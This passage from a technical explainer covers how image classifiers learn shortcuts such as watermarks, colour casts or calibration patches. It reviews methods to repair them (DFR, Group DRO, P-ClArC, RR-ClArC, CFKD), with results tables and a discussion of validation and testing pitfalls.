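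The COMPAS pair carries a similar risk. A linear model that adds the same amount to every African American defendant's risk score has identical coefficients for both people, so its explanations are perfectly stable by the 2018 measure. The developer has to compare the two outputs to find out whether race affects the prediction.

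## Retraining an image classifier to stop using a known shortcut

Once a developer has confirmed that an image classifier relies on a shortcut, the simplest remedy is to delete the training pictures that contain it and train again. Anders, Weber and colleagues point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) that this also discards the useful information in those pictures, and that training a large model twice can be very expensive. If nearly every picture of a class contains the shortcut, deleting them leaves almost no examples of that class to train on.

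Researchers have therefore looked for ways to repair trained models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares five of these methods under difficult conditions. The best ones helped a lot, but the shortcut failed in so few images that choosing the best version of a repaired model was partly guesswork.

### Eight exceptions among 800 pictures

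Delzer and Bender wanted to imitate fields like medicine, where data is scarce, so for most tasks they used only 800 pictures for training and 200 validation pictures for choosing settings. Each task had two classes and a cue with two values, which makes four groups.

In the symmetric version of a dataset, the cue had one value in 98% of one class and the other value in 98% of the other class. That left two minority groups in which the cue pointed to the wrong class, each with 8 training pictures and 2 validation pictures. In the asymmetric version, the two values were equally common in one class, so there was only one minority group.

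| Dataset | What the model should use | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of breast cancer in tissue | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Layers of cells around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

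Follicles is the exception. Its 1,507 pictures have a natural and weaker correlation, and its smallest group has 93 training pictures.

On symmetric Squares, the unrepaired classifier labeled 97.5% of the validation images correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of images from all four groups, its accuracy was 51.1% overall and 1.8% in the worst group. A developer who relied on ordinary validation accuracy would have missed this failure.

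### Penalising attributions to marked pixels

The idea of correcting a model through its explanations is older than any of the five repairs. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained networks to minimise

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

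The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if picture $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. In the second term, a person sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 for every pixel $d$ that the model should ignore. The derivative is a gradient attribution, so the loss rises whenever a marked pixel affects the predicted log probabilities. The third term keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

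Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training set, the shade of the square depended on the digit, but in the test set it was random. An ordinary network got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% when there were no squares. Penalising the network for using the squares brought accuracy back to the normal level. *Right on Time* later adapted this kind of penalty to time series.

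The method needs someone to mark the pixels, which doesn't work for a cue that covers the whole picture. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) brightened the hand X-rays of one age group, and a network learned to use the brightness. When they brightened all the test pictures, the network got 49.8% right. The pixel penalty didn't change that accuracy, because the marked region had to include the hand.

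### Five repairs, step by step

**Deep feature reweighting (DFR)** replaces only the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer weights them to get a score for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argue that the earlier layers often learn the relevant features even when the model relies on a shortcut (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, 2022). They trained a network on pictures in which every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird in front of land. On a test set with mixed backgrounds, its accuracy in the worst group was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it was 94%, so the network could recognise the birds.

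DFR therefore discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. This works well with enough held-out data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% in a version of the bird task with a 95% correlation, and from 46.9% to 88.3% in a blond-hair recognition task. But DFR can't recover information that the earlier layers have lost, so Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, train the new classifier on activations from all layers. They report significant gains on several benchmarks.

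**Group DRO**, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, changes what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, and eight exceptions among 800 hardly affect an average. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

In practice, the software updates the model on all the groups but gives more weight to those with high losses so far.

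Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the few exceptions, because every group's training loss then falls close to zero. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, saw this in the blond-hair task. With standard settings, ordinary training and Group DRO both got nearly all the training pictures right but had only 41.1% accuracy in the worst test group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented memorising, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training only 37.8%.

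They also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant, because models tend to do worse on new data from small groups than they did in training. In Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets, each group has either 392 or 8 training pictures, so the added term is seven times as large for the small groups.

**P-ClArC**, the projective form of class artifact compensation, comes from Anders and colleagues. It removes the cue from the activations. The developer takes pictures of one class, some with the cue and some without, and finds the direction $v$ in which the activations shift when the cue is present. One good estimate is the covariance between the activations and the cue's label. Using a single class keeps the difference between the classes out of $v$. A new layer then replaces the activations $a$ with

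$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z),$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of the pictures without the cue. Afterwards every picture has the same value along $v$, so the later layers can't use it.

How much of the cue the projection removes depends on how closely $v$ matches the true direction. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, the projection leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the shift that the cue causes in the activations. Dreyer and colleagues measured this cosine by adding cues to pictures and recording how the activations moved. It was above 0.9 for the covariance method and below 0.6 for the more common method of training a linear classifier to detect the cue. A cosine of 0.9 still leaves 44% of the shift, and a cosine of 0.6 leaves 80%. The projection also removes any useful information that lies along $v$.

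**RR-ClArC**, by Dreyer and colleagues, uses the same direction but retrains the later layers with a penalty,

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The expression in brackets is the slope of the output as the activations move along $v$. The penalty is the 2017 one with a direction inside the network in place of marked pixels, so it can handle shortcuts such as brightness or a colour cast. It can also apply to one class at a time. In one test, a timestamp was a shortcut for recognising tench, a kind of fish, but the network needed similar shapes to recognise digital clocks. P-ClArC made the network worse at recognising clocks and related classes, while RR-ClArC could avoid affecting them.

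**Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** adds new exceptions to the training data. A generative model changes each picture just enough for the classifier to change its answer, and a teacher who knows the task checks the result. Suppose the original shows an unsmiling face and the classifier now answers "smiling". If the altered face really is smiling, the picture isn't needed. If the only change is a bolder watermark, the teacher labels the picture "not smiling", and the developer adds it to the training data as another face for which the watermark is misleading. The developer then retrains the classifier. The developer doesn't need to know which pictures contain the cue, and CFKD can work even if the original data has no exceptions.

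### Accuracy after each repair

The table gives the average of the four groups' test accuracies, in per cent. For these runs, Delzer and Bender gave every method except CFKD the true group labels.

| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
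| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
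| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD performed best on six of the nine datasets and was the only method that made much difference on Blond. But unlike the other methods, it used a teacher, a second network trained on balanced data, which judged four altered versions of every training and validation picture. A human teacher would have to check up to 4,000 altered pictures for a dataset of 1,000. Bender also co-invented CFKD, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

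DFR was at a disadvantage because the researchers, to treat all the methods equally, gave it no extra data. On most datasets it had 32 pictures, 8 from each group, all of which the classifier had already seen. The classifier usually got all 32 right before the repair began, which left almost no error to learn from. The researchers also adjusted the existing last layer, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues train a new one from scratch. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 pictures and the classifier initially got only 81.6% of them right, accuracy rose by ten points. The low scores on the other datasets therefore seem to be due more to the shortage of data than to DFR itself.

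The averages also hide some bad results. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left the average unchanged but lowered the worst group's accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the cause, partly because judging whether an altered picture of tissue is realistic takes expert knowledge. On the symmetric version, CFKD and RR-ClArC had similar averages, but the worst group's accuracy was 45.9% with CFKD and 68.7% with RR-ClArC.

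### When the group labels come from SpRAy

Developers seldom have labels showing which pictures contain the cue. SpRAy can supply them by clustering the heatmaps, if a person can tell which clusters reflect the shortcut. Delzer and Bender got no usable labels this way for four of the nine datasets: both versions of Blond, asymmetric Smiling and symmetric Camelyon17. For the other five, they repeated the repairs with SpRAy's labels.

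| Dataset | No repair | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 86.8 | 76.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 90.4 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 59.6 | 54.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 68.8 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 76.1 |

Most scores are lower than with true labels, and RR-ClArC made the Follicles classifier worse than it was before the repair.

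SpRAy sometimes found the wrong cue. In Blond, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. In Camelyon17, a few pictures had a black bar across them and by chance were all in the same class, so the bar stood out more than the difference in colour cast. These cues could also be real shortcuts, but a developer who labelled the groups by them would be fixing a different fault from the one they intended to fix.

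The smallest groups had the least reliable labels, although they matter most for the repair. In symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, and only 6 of them belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers had to try many settings, plot the results in two dimensions and draw the boundaries by hand. They question whether someone who didn't already know the cue could have done the same.

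### Choosing a model with two validation pictures

In the second table, RR-ClArC's score of 86.8% on symmetric Squares with SpRAy's labels looks too high, since it scored 79.6% with the true labels. Only 3 of the 1,000 labels differed, which can hardly explain a gap of seven points. The way the researchers chose the final model is a more likely cause.

Each repair has settings, such as the layer to work on or the strength of a penalty. Delzer and Bender tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation pictures. When a minority group has two pictures, one mistake changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5.

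The search for a P-ClArC repair covered 13 layers, two classes from which to compute the direction and two ways of computing it, or 52 combinations. Suppose all 52 are poor repairs that get 30% of minority pictures right. Each has a 9% chance of passing validation by getting both of the minority pictures in the validation set right. If their results were independent, at least one would pass 99% of the time. A good repair that gets 80% of minority pictures right would pass only 64% of the time. Real combinations give related models, so these figures are rough, but a long search clearly makes it more likely that a poor repair will pass by luck.

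The experiments show the same problem. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC did best on the validation pictures when applied at layer 1, but best on the test set when applied at layer 6. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC produced a model that, despite the label errors, would have done about as well as the best model with true labels. It was among the 20 with the highest validation scores, but the researchers picked a much worse one because some of the validation pictures had the wrong labels.

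Methods with fewer settings are less affected. Group DRO had only one setting to tune, which probably helps explain its steadier results. When the validation data shares the shortcut, Ross and colleagues raise $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal, rather than using validation accuracy. They found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

If the cue is easy to edit, a developer can also create the missing validation pictures. Adding a faint watermark to one copy of each of the 200 pictures in symmetric Smiling and a bold watermark to another would produce 100 pictures for every group. Gender and tissue staining are much harder to edit, so the developer would need to find more real exceptions. It may be worth using some of these exceptions for validation even if that leaves fewer for training.

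### What stays in the network

A repaired model may still contain the shortcut. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) looked for it in skin lesion classifiers. In the training data, 47% of the benign lesions had a coloured calibration patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers inserted patches into malignant test images. A ResNet-18 network recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% of those with one.

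For each neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they drew a heatmap of the parts of a picture that activated it. The neuron spurious score is the share of the heatmap's strongest region that falls on the patch, averaged over $N$ pictures:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|B_{ij}\cap M_j|}{|B_{ij}|}.$$

$B_{ij}$ is the set of pixels in the strongest region for neuron $i$ and picture $j$, and $M_j$ is the set of pixels that the patch covers. A score of 0 means that the neuron's strongest regions never overlap the patch, and 1 means that they always lie entirely within it.

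Switching off the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised the worst group's accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Many other neurons responded to the patch in some pictures and to the lesion in others, so the neurons that responded to the patch could not all be removed without also removing some that responded to the lesion. The table compares two more thorough repairs. PruSC learns which connections to cut throughout the network, and it removed about half of them here.

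| Repair | Worst-group accuracy | Average neuron spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.40 |
| DFR | 71% | 0.39 |
| PruSC | 73% | 0.18 |

DFR nearly doubled the worst group's accuracy and set 80% of the last layer's weights to zero, but the neurons it kept were just as focused on the patch as before. The same happened with a vision transformer, another common kind of image network. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le and colleagues had also examined single neurons after this kind of repair. They conclude that DFR changes how the network combines its neurons but doesn't truly eliminate the shortcut.

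The repaired model can still have neurons that respond to the patch even if its output no longer depends on it. The last layer can use a neuron that responds only to the patch to subtract the patch's effect on other neurons, and deleting that neuron would then bring the shortcut back. Because information about the patch remains available, further training on biased data could easily make the last layer use it again.

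Removing the information can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers searched for a smaller network within the trained one, using data that excluded benign lesions with patches. The resulting network treated benign lesions the same with or without a patch, but its accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. Some of the connections that detected patches apparently also helped detect cancer.

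### Checking that a repair worked

The most direct way to check a repair is an intervention test on many pictures, with and without the cue. Dreyer and colleagues did this for the brightened hand X-rays. Before the repair, the network classified 78.8% of the normal pictures and 49.8% of the brightened ones correctly. After RR-ClArC, it classified 78.8% and 77.7% correctly. Testing both kinds of picture is necessary because a repair can remove the shortcut by ruining the model. In one skin lesion classifier, P-ClArC lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 84.2% to 19.7%.

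To test whether a classifier still uses a shortcut, it is safer to replace the cue with the one that normally goes with the other class than to blank it out. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut. They note that a black top half can still hint at the class paired with 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

If nobody can edit the cue convincingly, the developer needs real pictures that show the cue without the class and others that show the class without the cue, with enough in each group. Estimating a group's accuracy to within five points takes roughly 250 pictures if that accuracy is about 80%. The developer should not have used any of these pictures for training or for choosing the settings. The developer should also test any other cue that might replace the old one, as happened with the factory press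 in *Right on Time*.

Heatmaps can reveal a repair that has clearly failed, but a clean heatmap doesn't prove that a repair worked. Dreyer and colleagues used heatmaps to check whether their directions captured the right cue. On three of the four datasets, the heatmaps looked equally sensible for every method of computing the direction, including methods whose directions turned out to be badly aligned. Anders and colleagues cite evidence that a model can be altered to produce arbitrary attribution maps without changing its predictions, so a penalty on explanations can't guarantee that the model's behaviour has changed.

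Penalties on gradients can miss a shortcut because they measure slopes only at the training pictures. Suppose the watermark in each training picture is either faint or bold. A classifier's raw score for "smiling" is −5 for faint watermarks and 5 for bold ones, and it changes only in between, where there are no pictures. The slope is then zero at every training picture, so the penalty is zero and a gradient heatmap shows nothing at the watermark. Yet making a faint watermark bold on an unsmiling face would raise the score by 10 and change the answer to "smiling".
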